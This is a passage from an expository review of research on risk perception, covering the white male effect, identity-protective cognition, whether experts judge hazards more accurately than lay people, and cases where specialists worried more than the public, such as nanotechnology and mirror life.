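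### Identity-protective cognition

The link with individualism suggested another explanation. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued that people decide which dangers to fear partly according to the kind of society they prefer. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues combined this idea with psychological research on how belonging to a group affects thinking. They proposed that people accept or reject evidence of risk according to whether it threatens their group and their standing in it, a tendency they called identity-protective cognition.

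If a man who owns a chemical plant accepted that its emissions were dangerous, he would have to agree that the government had grounds to restrict it, and the friends who admire him for building it up might think less of him. He is therefore inclined to look hard for flaws in a study that reports harm and to accept a reassuring one quickly. A neighbour who thinks businesses have too much power has the opposite inclination. Both can do this honestly and without noticing.

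This account makes a more specific prediction than the earlier ones, which is that white men will be sceptical about a risk only if their social standing depends on the activity that creates it and they belong to a culture that gives white men standing for that activity. It also predicts that other people will be just as defensive about whatever their own standing depends on.

In the summer of 2004, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,844 Americans, including extra African Americans to compare racial groups. They measured each person's worldview on two scales. Hierarchists are comfortable with unequal ranks and distinct social roles, while egalitarians are not. Individualists expect people to look after themselves, while solidarists expect society to look after its members. The researchers split the sample at the median score on each scale to form four groups. Their 2005 draft of *Gender, Race,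 and Risk Perception* gives each group's average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution, with higher numbers meaning more concern.

| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical solidarists | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
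| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Concern differed by up to 0.62 between white men with different worldviews, about twice the overall difference of 0.30 between white men and white women. Egalitarian white men were more concerned than hierarchical white women. Of the white men, 49% were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men, which partly explains why white men's average concern was so low. Black respondents' concern hardly varied with worldview, but only about a dozen of the Black men were hierarchical individualists, so the average for that group is not very reliable.

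The difference between white men and white women was 0.29 among hierarchical individualists but only 0.12 among egalitarian solidarists, where it could have been due to chance. When Kahan and colleagues added a variable for hierarchical white men to their statistical model, sex and race no longer had a significant effect. They concluded that the white male effect came entirely from these men's extreme scepticism.

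"Extreme" may be too strong, because about two-thirds of the white men in the sample counted as hierarchical. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, has since attributed the effect to a narrower group, white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic, who make up less than a sixth of the population. The 2004 figures fit this version less well, because white women were also significantly more concerned than white men among hierarchical solidarists and egalitarian individualists. The group's later surveys about climate change fit it better, because no meaningful difference by sex or race remained once the researchers had allowed for the scepticism of white hierarchical individualist men.

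### Hazards on which the pattern changes

Kahan and colleagues asked about guns and abortion as well as environmental risks, because they could not distinguish identity-protective cognition from a general indifference to danger using environmental risks alone.

White men who were hierarchical individualists saw the least danger in guns (an average of 2.05), and white women with the same worldview saw more (2.42). Among egalitarian solidarists, white men and white women saw almost the same danger (3.05 and 3.06), and both saw significantly more than Black men (2.73) and Black women (2.80) did.

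The question about abortion was whether women who have one put their health in danger. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical women to be the most likely to say yes, because they gain standing from motherhood and may see abortion as devaluing it. Hierarchists, who had been the least concerned about pollution and guns, were the most concerned about abortion. Among white hierarchists, women rated the danger higher than men did, and among white egalitarians the sexes did not differ significantly. The theory did less well on race. African Americans rated abortion as riskier than white people did, and allowing for worldview did not reduce this difference.

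The usual pattern reversed when a later Cultural Cognition Project survey of 800 people asked how much risk high business taxes posed to health, safety or prosperity. White men were more worried than everyone else and, as with climate change, hierarchical individualists accounted for the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that white men are simply calmer or tend to choose low numbers on rating scales. It also suggests that the white male effect depends partly on which risks researchers ask about. A questionnaire about taxes, regulation and gun confiscation might have found white men more worried than others.

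These surveys are good evidence that values affect how people of different sexes and races rate risks. They are much weaker evidence that people are protecting their standing. The researchers measured worldviews and risk ratings in the same interview and did not try to change either. In the draft, Kahan and colleagues acknowledged that worldviews might influence perceived risk through several mechanisms and called for research to identify which ones do.

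One simpler explanation is that liking or disliking something affects how risky people think it is, as it did for students who had only a few seconds to answer. Someone who dislikes business taxes would call them risky, and someone who likes owning a gun would call it safe, whether or not their standing was at stake. McCright and Dunlap found that political conservatism explained white men's ratings of many environmental risks in much the same way as worldview did, and suggested that a wish to defend the existing social order might also play a part. Kahan thought this motive and the wish to protect one's own standing were probably rival explanations, and wanted a study to test them against each other.

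Worldviews also leave most differences between individuals unexplained. Age, sex, race, income, education, political views and a taste for thrills together accounted for 21% of the variation in concern about the environment, and adding the two worldview scales raised this to 27%.

### Biology and scientific training

Before 1994, researchers had mostly tried to explain why women worried more than men, without considering race. Some thought that women were more concerned about health because they give birth and because society teaches them to care for others. Others thought that physical vulnerability, for instance to rape, made women more alert to other dangers. Flynn and colleagues argued that their results counted against a biological explanation, because biological differences between the sexes should affect non-white people too, and non-white men and women had given similar ratings. They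 differed significantly on only one hazard, stress.

That argument is weaker than it first seems. The survey included only 97 non-white men and 117 non-white women, too few to detect small differences reliably. Their average ratings differed by 0.2, not much less than the 0.3 between white men and white women. In the larger sample used by Satterfield and colleagues, non-white women rated 10 of the 19 hazards significantly higher than non-white men did, though only two of these differences remained significant under a stricter statistical test. Black and Hispanic women gave higher average ratings than men of the same background on 13 of the hazards, but Asian women did so on only five.

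Biology alone seems unlikely to explain a difference that disappears among egalitarians asked about guns. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the economist Julie Nelson reviewed studies from economics and psychology that reported greater risk aversion in women. She found that the size of the difference varied widely between settings and that experimenters could make it disappear by changing the conditions. Biology might have a small influence alongside social factors, but opinion surveys are a poor way to detect it.

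Researchers also suggested that women were more worried because society had discouraged them from studying science and technology, so they knew less about both. This would hardly explain why women in 1992–93 were also more worried than men about AIDS and alcohol. A better test is to compare male and female scientists.

For *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic sent a questionnaire to a random selection of biologists and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than the women did. Differences in the amount of scientific training did not explain this gap, nor did differences in attitudes to nature, technology or the ethics of imposing risks.

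The difference between the sexes added to the difference between life scientists and physical scientists, so one would expect women in the life sciences to give the highest ratings and men in the physical sciences the lowest. Women among the British toxicologists had also rated most hazards higher than men had. When researchers compare specialists with the public, a mostly male sample of specialists will therefore tend to give lower ratings for that reason alone.

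Education tends to lower risk ratings. In the 1997–98 survey, it was a stronger predictor than race once Satterfield and colleagues controlled for vulnerability and beliefs about injustice. But education did not remove the difference between men and women in the public, and a scientific career did not remove it among scientists. The surveys of scientists compared them only by sex, so they cannot show whether white male scientists differ from their non-white male colleagues.

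### Exceptions and local studies

The label "white male effect" is too narrow for some American data. In a 2003 study by Palmer, which Kahan and colleagues mention, Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks low, as white men did. White and Taiwanese-American women, African Americans and Mexican Americans rated them higher. Finucane and colleagues also found that Asian men's views of certain risks were closer to those of white men. The 1992–93 survey could not have shown this, because it included only eight Asian men and the researchers grouped them with other non-white men. Asian men's low ratings are hard to explain purely by the privileges of being white, though they could fit an explanation based on worldview or income.

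Rivers, Arvai and Slovic looked for a comparable group among African Americans. *Beyond Black and White* (Grear, 2010) reports that they surveyed 403 people recruited through announcements in several states, so the sample was not random. They expected Black men who were well educated, conservative and trusting of authority to see little risk, as white men with those traits do. But education, political orientation, trust in authority and a sense of control were all unrelated to how risky Black respondents thought the hazards were.

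Black men did, however, tend to see less risk than Black women, which may be why *Beyond a Simple Case of Black and White* says that something similar to the white male effect exists among African Americans. If so, the two effects share a difference between the sexes but not the traits that go with it. Conservatism may also mean something different to Black respondents. In Kahan and colleagues' survey, a more hierarchical outlook made white people see guns as much safer but had little effect on Black people's views.

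Studies of heavily polluted places suggest that the effect does not depend on distance from the hazard. Marshall (2004), in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, surveyed residents of "Cancer Alley", the industrial stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. White men there were unusually accepting of environmental risks, Black women were unusually worried, and these two groups accounted for most of the differences by sex and race. Both groups remained unusual after statistical adjustment for other characteristics. The term "white male effect" therefore leaves out Black women's greater worry. Satterfield and colleagues made a similar point about their national survey, in which non-white women often gave the highest risk ratings.

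Marshall, Picou and Formichella (2003), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions And The White Male Effect*, found that white men in the counties around Mobile Bay, on Alabama's Gulf coast, were more accepting of environmental risks than other groups, especially of risks to human health and safety. These counties have heavy industry and so much mercury pollution that residents are warned about eating fish. Living near the pollution had evidently not made the groups' views converge, perhaps because white men and other residents differed in their exposure to it or their dependence on local industries.

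Researchers can test whether inequality produces the effect by looking at Sweden, where men and women are more equal than in the United States. In a 2005 survey of 1,472 Swedes, men and women did not differ significantly in overall perceived risk, but people with foreign backgrounds saw more risk than native-born people did. Both findings would be expected if having less power makes people more worried.

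Olofsson and Öhman (2015) complicated the Swedish evidence by combining data from 2005 and 2008 and separating different kinds of risk. Men rated familiar and dreaded risks lower than women did, but rated controllable risks higher. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average, so Swedish men and women may disagree more than the first result implied. Sex still mattered less than in the American studies. People with foreign backgrounds rated both dreaded and controllable risks higher, which is closer to what an explanation based on inequality would predict.

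## Is the gap real, and are experts more accurate?

In 2001, Rowe and Wright reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts' judgments of risk with lay people's. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. They also noted that part of the gap could be due to gender rather than expertise, because most specialists are men and men tend to rate risks lower than women do.

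The first of these conclusions sounds odd, because most of the nine studies reported large differences. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) lists only two exceptions. Safety managers in the North Sea oil and gas industry saw its hazards much as lay people did, and undergraduates rated countries' political risk much as professional analysts did. Rowe and Wright did not deny that the averages differed in the other studies, but they doubted that expertise was the reason.

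### Who was in the samples

The best-known of the nine studies, the 1979 ranking of 30 hazards, had only 15 experts. Rae and Alexander (2017) note in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that these experts included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. Wright and colleagues thought it very unlikely that such people had expert knowledge of hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans.

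These 15 experts gave higher risk scores than all three lay groups to 26 of the 30 items, although the study is often cited as evidence that experts are calmer. The scoring method may explain this. Participants scored every item relative to the least risky one, and the experts used a much wider range of numbers. Someone who rates driving as 100 times as risky as the safest item isn't necessarily more worried about it than someone who rates it as 20 times as risky.

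Later studies used larger and more specialised samples, but the experts in them differed from the public in more than expertise. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) cites a Dutch survey about the millennium bug, the feared failure of computers at the start of 2000. Men made up 93% of the computer experts and 63% of the lay people. The experts were also ten years younger on average, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41% of the lay people. Other researchers published so few details about their participants that readers cannot check for such differences.

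An invented example shows how the make-up of a sample can produce a gap. Suppose men give a hazard an average rating of 40 out of 100 and women give it 55, whether or not they are experts. A public that is 49% male then has an average of

$$0.49\times 40+0.51\times 55\approx 47.7$$

and a group of experts that is 90% male has an average of

$$0.90\times 40+0.10\times 55=41.5$$

The experts' average is about six points lower, although expertise has had no effect on anyone's rating. In general, if $m_P$ and $m_E$ are the shares of men in the public and among the experts, and $M$ and $W$ are the average ratings of men and women, the gap due to sex alone is

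$$(m_E-m_P)(W-M)$$

A researcher can remove this part of the gap by comparing male experts with other men and female experts with other women. If male experts averaged 32 and female experts 47, each group would average eight points below other people of the same sex. The raw gap would be about 14 points, with six coming from the different shares of men and women in the samples and eight from something else.

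The same formula gives an upper limit on how much of the gap sex can explain in a real survey. Of the Canadian toxicologists described earlier, 77% were men, compared with 49% of the public, a difference of about 28 percentage points. The toxicologists were 31 points less likely than the public to agree that cancer in animals implies cancer in humans. Even if every woman agreed with that statement and every man disagreed, sex would account for only 28 of the 31 points. With a more realistic difference of 20 points between men and women, it would account for fewer than six.

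Judging by the American survey, education probably explains little of the rest of the gap. Differences in who was sampled could easily produce a gap of a few points on a rating scale, but they are a poor explanation for the largest gaps on technical questions.

Making the groups more alike creates other problems. Thomson and colleagues note that computer experts are typically young, highly educated men, so a sample matched to the public would not represent the profession. Adjusting for education is especially awkward because long study is part of how people become experts, so the adjustment may remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

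### Comparing more similar people

Thomson and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school. The pilots had flown for an average of 2,412 hours and the trainees for 55. The researchers could not match the two groups on age, which averaged about 34 for the pilots and 23 for the trainees.

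Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The pilots gave significantly lower ratings to five of them.

| Incident | Share of recorded incidents | Pilots' rating | Trainees' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical failure | 0% | 29.6 | 49.8 |
| Birdstrike | 0% | 30.3 | 46.3 |
| Lightning strike | 0% | 48.5 | 68.9 |
| Main rotor blade failure | 2.5% | 60.4 | 76.9 |
| Hydraulic failure | 7.4% | 49.4 | 60.2 |

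On average, the pilots rated four of the other eight incidents slightly higher than the trainees did, so they were not more relaxed about everything. With 13 comparisons, some differences can look significant by chance, and only the difference for electrical failure would remain significant after a strict correction for this.

The pilots' ratings also followed the accident record more closely. The average correlation between a person's ratings and the frequency of the incidents was 0.29 for pilots and −0.04 for trainees. Even 0.29 is low, partly because the pilots also considered how harmful an incident might be. Among equally common incidents, they gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone. The record was also a rough standard, because its percentages are consistent with a total of only 81 incidents and three of the 13 kinds had never occurred.

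Thomson and colleagues suggested that training had distorted the trainees' judgments. Instructors discuss rare failures about as much as common ones, so trainees may come to think both are equally likely. If so, the trainees may have been less accurate than people who had never heard of these failures, and the study cannot show how pilots compare with the general public.

*Expert and lay judgements of danger and recklessness in adventure sports* (Ebert and Durbach, 2022) compared how 362 experienced skiers and 2,080 lay people rated descriptions of someone else's planned outing. If they had rated their own danger on a slope, beginners and experts would have been rating different risks. The skiers rated the outings as less dangerous, and their ratings changed more with the stated death rate, which was about 1 in 160,000 in some descriptions and 1 in 1,600 in others. Most of the lay people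 in the first survey were women, which may partly explain the difference in average ratings, but less obviously explains why lay people responded less to the hundredfold change in the death rate.

Researchers can also separate the effects of specialist knowledge from those of a general scientific education by including experts from other fields. *Expert and public perceptions of gene-edited crops* compared molecular biologists, experts in other fields and the lay public in a sample of 3,197 people in Japan. The groups differed in how they perceived the technology's risks, benefits and value. Comprehensive comparisons of experts and non-experts are relatively rare, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024).

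Researchers who think sampling doesn't fully explain the gap can also point to its pattern across hazards. In the American survey of 1992–93, white women rated every hazard as riskier than white men did. If specialists' ratings were low only because most specialists are men, they should be low for every hazard. But *Radiation risk perception* reports that experts rated medical X-rays and natural radiation as riskier than the public did, and nuclear waste and nuclear accidents as less risky, a mix much like the earlier findings on X-rays and radon.

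This is a good reply to the claim that the gap merely reflects who was in the samples, but it does not show that knowledge causes the gap. Self-selection could produce the same pattern. Sjöberg suggested in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (Times Higher Education) that familiarity and a feeling of competence might explain nuclear-waste experts' low ratings.

### Testing accuracy against deaths

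A gap in either direction does not show which group is right. Of the nine studies, only the one by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared both groups' answers with a factual standard. In that study, the experts' risk scores correlated more closely with annual deaths than the lay groups' scores did.

Wright and colleagues did not think this showed that the experts were more accurate. If lay people took "risk" to include more than deaths, their scores would match the death toll less well even if they knew it perfectly. A correlation also doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall. Someone who multiplied every true death toll by ten would have a correlation of 1. For nuclear power, the death toll was itself an uncertain estimate by experts, so agreeing with it did not prove that a judgment was accurate.

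Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, ran a fairer test. They compared life insurance underwriters, who assess how likely applicants are to die, with university students, and asked both groups for frequencies of death instead of ratings of risk. One task was to estimate the chance of dying from a condition. Another was to estimate the chance of dying from it for someone who already has it. The two are related by

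$$P(\text{death from }X)=P(X)\times P(\text{death}\mid X)$$

If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and kills a fifth of those affected, the probability that any given person will die of it is one in 5,000, and the probability that someone who has it will die of it is one in five. The chief underwriter said the second kind of estimate captured the essence of his daily work.

The students and the underwriters both put the causes of death in roughly the right order but overestimated the probabilities. The students did no worse than the underwriters at estimating these directly. The participants also compared causes of death in pairs, judging which was deadlier and by how many times. The underwriters were not significantly better at picking the deadlier cause, but their ratios were significantly closer to the truth. Both groups underestimated the ratios. For example, someone might say that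 one disease killed 20 times as many people as another when it really killed 100 times as many.

The underwriters therefore had a real but small advantage, on a task chosen to suit them. Rae and Alexander stress that underwriters regularly see the kind of data used to check their answers, but most people who assess the risk of major accidents do not. But the students may have been better with numbers than the average adult, so the underwriters might have had a larger advantage over the general public.

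### When experts' probabilities are reliable

Good probability judgments are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. American weather forecasters are very well calibrated, and for some kinds of weather their forecasts have beaten the available statistical methods. Studies have also found good calibration in forecasts of interest rates and horse races and among bridge players, but poor calibration among clinical psychologists and judges of maize.

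Wright and colleagues explain these differences with two conditions that Bolger and Wright proposed in 1994. The task must resemble the expert's usual work, including how they express the answer. The expert must also be able to learn the task, which requires relevant data and regular feedback on earlier judgments. Weather forecasters meet both conditions because they use probabilities every day, have plenty of data, and soon find out whether it rained. Bolger and Wright reviewed 15 studies of expert performance, of which six found good performance and nine found poor, and the two conditions seemed to account for the pattern.

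Underwriters meet the first condition but not the second. Their training rewards agreement with senior colleagues, and a bad decision may become apparent only when a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy.

Frequent feedback is not enough to make people's judgments accurate if they ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet one study found them no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track. Feedback can also mislead. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may give it poor service, receive a poor tip and conclude that he was right.

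Thomson and colleagues argued that experts can learn about rare events without constant feedback. After a helicopter accident, a committee investigates the causes and sends a report to every unit, so pilots learn from other pilots' accidents. The chance of hydraulic failure also stays fairly constant, unlike the chance of rain, so lessons from an old accident remain useful longer.

### Reactor accidents and low doses of chemicals

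Severe reactor accidents give experts very little feedback on their estimates. The worst-case meltdown quoted in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. Suppose the true figure is 100 times higher, or one in a million, and an engineer follows 400 reactors for a 40-year career. That is 16,000 reactor-years, and the chance of seeing no such accident is

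$$e^{-16{,}000/1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.98$$

The engineer could be wrong by a factor of 100 and would almost certainly retire without finding out. Rae and Alexander argue that experts who give such a low probability are in practice endorsing the design and the way it was made safe, though they express this as a number. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman's remark about NASA that "engineering judgement" just meant "they're going to make up numbers".

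Engineers do have better evidence about the parts of a reactor. Pumps and valves fail often enough for people to count the failures, and engineers can use physics to predict how quickly fuel heats up without cooling. Less severe accidents can also expose mistakes in the models. But to calculate the probability of a meltdown from this evidence, analysts need a complete list of the ways parts and operators can fail together. Gaps in such a list are hard to notice, as they were for the mechanics who overlooked missing causes in the diagram of why a car would not start.

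Toxicologists get feedback from experiments on animals at high doses, but they get hardly any from people exposed to low doses. In the earlier example, the one-hit model gave an added cancer risk of about 7 in a million from a small daily dose. Suppose a million people take that dose and 400,000 would have developed cancer anyway. Chance would typically move the total up or down by about 500, so nobody could detect seven extra cases. The cancers might also take decades to appear, by which time people would have encountered many other chemicals.

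Experts can be badly wrong in such conditions. Wright and colleagues cite "mad cow disease" in Britain in the early 1990s, when experts had to judge whether people could catch it from infected beef. Politicians quoted the experts' judgments selectively to reassure the public, and those judgments poorly predicted the later deaths. Rae and Alexander add that experts who lack good data may give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. The geotechnical engineers' ranges for the embankment were also too narrow.

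Defenders of experts can reply that feedback is only one source of accuracy. Rae and Alexander think experts may deserve special weight when they understand the mechanism that causes the harm, especially if it involves a few physical laws from a single field. They also report a dissenting view from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who suggested that a little knowledge of a subject improves forecasts but further expertise adds nothing.

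The defenders have a fairly strong case on low doses of chemicals. A toxicologist may be unable to tell whether a trace of a carcinogen will cause seven cancers in a million people or none, but either answer is much closer to the truth than the belief that anyone exposed will probably get cancer. Toxicologists have this advantage because they understand dose, and it doesn't depend on decades of feedback. Nuclear engineers also know far more than the public about how reactors work, but that knowledge helps them less in estimating the chance of a disaster, which may begin with a failure that nobody has thought of.

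## Hazards that specialists rated higher than the public

Specialists have sometimes been more worried than the public, as radiation experts were about medical X-rays and radon. Other examples include cigarettes and an organism that nobody has built yet.

### Everyday health risks and climate change

Krewski, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada*, compared ratings of 30 hazards by 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists with ratings by a sample of the Canadian public. Both surveys took place in 2004 and used the same 1-to-4 scale as the earlier Canadian surveys. The experts rated five hazards higher than the public did: smoking, obesity, physical inactivity, poverty and natural health products. The public gave significantly higher ratings to 20 hazards, and the remaining five showed no reliable difference. Across all 30, the experts'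 average rating was 2.68 and the public's was 3.02.

Both groups rated smoking and obesity "high" more often than any other hazard, though the experts rated them higher than the public did. The groups disagreed much more about the rank of natural health products, which came ninth among the experts and last among the public. The experts considered these products riskier than prescription drugs. The public's low rating fits its trust in natural chemicals, described earlier.

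Specialists may have rated smoking, obesity and inactivity higher than the public did because they judge risk by counting deaths. This explains their rating of natural health products less well, since these presumably kill far fewer people than alcohol, which the experts rated lower than the public did. The physicians may also have been unrepresentative. Krewski and colleagues put questionnaires in 1,500 copies of a medical newsletter and got 75 back, and doctors who care a lot about public health were probably the most likely to reply.

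There is little evidence that specialists worry more than the public about climate change. In the Pew survey described earlier, the 37-point gap between scientists and the public was about whether human activity is causing climate change, not how dangerous it is. In the Canadian surveys, experts rated climate change as a lower risk to Canadians' health than the public did (2.41 against 2.77), although they thought the risk more uncertain. A toxicologist may have no doubt that people are warming the planet and still expect few Canadians to fall ill because of it. None of these surveys singled out climate scientists, whose ratings would be the most relevant to compare with the public's.

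### Nanotechnology

Surveys have reached opposite conclusions about whether scientists or the public worry more about nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Materials can behave differently at this size. Silver, for example, is harmless in bulk but kills bacteria as nanoparticles, so manufacturers have added the nanoparticles to food containers.

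In 2007, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues asked 1,015 American adults and 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers, in identical wording, whether they thought nanotechnology might lead to each of seven harms (*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*). The scientists and engineers came from a list of about 1,000 US authors with at least five citations for their work in the field.

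Scientists were more worried than the public about two of seven possible hazards of nanotechnology: pollution and new health problems. More than 30% of the scientists were concerned about health, compared with 20% of the public, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*. For pollution, the figures were 20% and 15%, a barely statistically significant difference. The public was more worried about the other five: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots.

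So most of the scientists expressed neither concern. Those who did may have been thinking of how little anyone knew, since Scheufele summed up the scientists' position as "we don't know. The research hasn't been done." Scientists and policy makers had been debating the lack of safety research for some time, with little media coverage. In November 2006 an environmental group asked the US government to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles. Amazon and another retailer responded by deleting the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products, but the public hardly noticed.

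In a Swiss study published earlier the same year, *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (2007), Siegrist, Keller and colleagues gave 375 lay people and 46 experts short descriptions of 20 uses of nanotechnology, along with asbestos, mobile phones and genetically modified tomatoes. Both groups rated asbestos the riskiest, but the results for nanotechnology followed the usual pattern, with experts seeing much less risk than the public in every category, as Nanowerk reported in *Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007). Lay people gave their highest nanotechnology ratings to sunscreen, ammunition, food packaging and devices that release medicines.

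The questions probably explain much of the conflict. Scheufele and colleagues asked about nanotechnology as a whole, whereas the Swiss participants rated particular products, some of which people eat or put on their skin. Scholz and Siegrist (2008), in *Low Risks, High Public Concern?*, add that the Swiss researchers had to tell participants about possible risks and benefits because the public knew so little about the technology. (They write in their conclusion that lay people saw less risk than experts, but this contradicts the rest of their paper and is clearly a slip.) *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (Simons, Zimmer and colleagues, 2009) attributed the public's low concern to a lack of vivid, frightening images of harm. Describing a sunscreen and its possible risks partly supplies such an image.

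The samples differed too. The Swiss study's 46 experts were a convenience sample, and *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* describes the European experts as scientists at a single conference. The American sample was larger and more systematic. It was probably mostly male, since a later survey that chose nanotechnology researchers in a similar way found that 89% were men. Men tend to rate risks lower than women do, so the sex of the American scientists is unlikely to explain why they worried more.

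*Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (Capon, Gillespie and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2013 Australian survey that, like the American one, asked the public and academics the same questions. Of the 1,355 members of the public, 66% agreed that manufactured nanomaterials were a risk to their health, compared with 27% of the 301 academics. Asking both groups the same questions therefore doesn't always produce the American result.

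The Australian academics and the American scientists gave similar answers, but 66% of the Australian public saw a health risk, compared with 20% of the American public. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions and were six years apart. Capon and colleagues had also just told respondents that nanomaterials were in more than 1,000 products, including food containers, cosmetics and sunscreens. The public's answers varied widely by product, with 85% seeing a risk in nanomaterials in food but only 40% in tennis racquets and computers.

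Capon and colleagues also told people to consider benefits as well as risks when answering. Scholz and Siegrist distinguish "pure" risk, which includes only harms, from "speculative" risk, which includes benefits too. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and value $u_i$, with harms negative, the two are

$$R_{\text{pure}}=\sum_{u_i<0}p_i\,u_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{speculative}}=\sum_i p_i\,u_i$$

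Suppose a chemist and a shopper agree that a new sunscreen has a 10% chance of doing harm worth −50 points, so its pure risk is −5 for both. They also agree that it has a 90% chance of working better than the old one, a benefit the chemist values at 10 points and the shopper at 2. The overall score is +4 for the chemist and −3.2 for the shopper. The shopper might well call the sunscreen a risk and the chemist might not, even though they expect the same harm. Scientists who are enthusiastic about nanotechnology would therefore tend to appear less worried on the Australian questions than on the American ones, which listed each harm separately.

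### Recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists have twice warned of dangers in their own field before most people had heard of them. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

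The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. No one traced any illness to the new organisms, and most molecular biologists came to think they had overestimated the danger. The institutes began to relax the rules within a few years. By then, the public debate had turned against the biologists.

Slovic and colleagues used this episode to illustrate "availability", the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to imagine or remember. On this view, discussing a remote danger can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Availability may partly explain the public's worry, but the biologists had also given people a good reason to worry by stopping their own experiments.

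The more recent alarm is about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things consistently use only one. All known organisms have "right-handed" DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about such organisms in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

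Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explained that antibodies might not work against a mirror bacterium even if the immune system detected it, and that antibiotics might fail too. The viruses and single-celled predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognise it. The bacterium could then multiply through people, livestock, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop it.

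Some of those who warned about mirror life had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included scientists who received a $3 million US government grant for that purpose in 2019. Researchers, funders and policy makers later signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

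Mirror life remains hypothetical. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimated that it could be created in 10 to 30 years, and Ireland knew of no group working on it. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make it was growing. Laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material.

Neither alarm establishes that specialists in general were more worried than the public. People sign a warning because they agree with it, so 38 signatures cannot show what the average biologist thinks, and most of the public had no opinion to compare with theirs. Biologists also had less to lose by giving up mirror bacteria than by giving up recombinant DNA. Mirror bacteria would have "limited practical benefit", according to *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides about the warning. Recombinant DNA promised new medicines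 and a powerful research tool, which gave biologists a strong reason to resume their experiments.

### Three possible rules

Specialists might worry more than the public about hazards that people have grown used to or never noticed, or about new hazards with no record of harm. Or the difference might depend on the type of specialist, with those who study a technology's harms worrying more than those who build it. The table compares these three possible patterns with cases in which specialists worried more than the public and cases in which they worried less.

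| Hazard and specialists | Specialists' concern | Familiar to the public or unnoticed | New, with no record of harm | Specialists mainly study harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and obesity: physicians and toxicologists | Higher | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health effects of nanotechnology: US researchers | Higher | Yes | Largely | No |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974: molecular biologists | Higher (no survey) | Yes | Yes | No |
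| Mirror life in 2024: biologists | Higher (no survey) | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Alcohol and suntanning: physicians and toxicologists | Lower | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nanomaterials: Australian academics | Lower | Yes, until the interview | Largely | No |
| GM food around 2000: Swedish experts | Lower | No | Yes | Mixed |
| Pesticides: toxicologists | Lower | No | No | Yes |

*Scientists versus Regulators* (2014) is the best test of whether specialists' jobs affect how they judge risk. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues surveyed 404 American and Canadian nanotechnology experts: 180 who developed nanomaterials, 121 who studied their effects on health and the environment, and 103 who worked on risk or regulation in government. Among developers, 61% thought the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, compared with 44% of safety scientists and 28% of the government group. Developers also gave the lowest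 average risk ratings in all 14 situations in the survey, such as factory work with nanomaterials.

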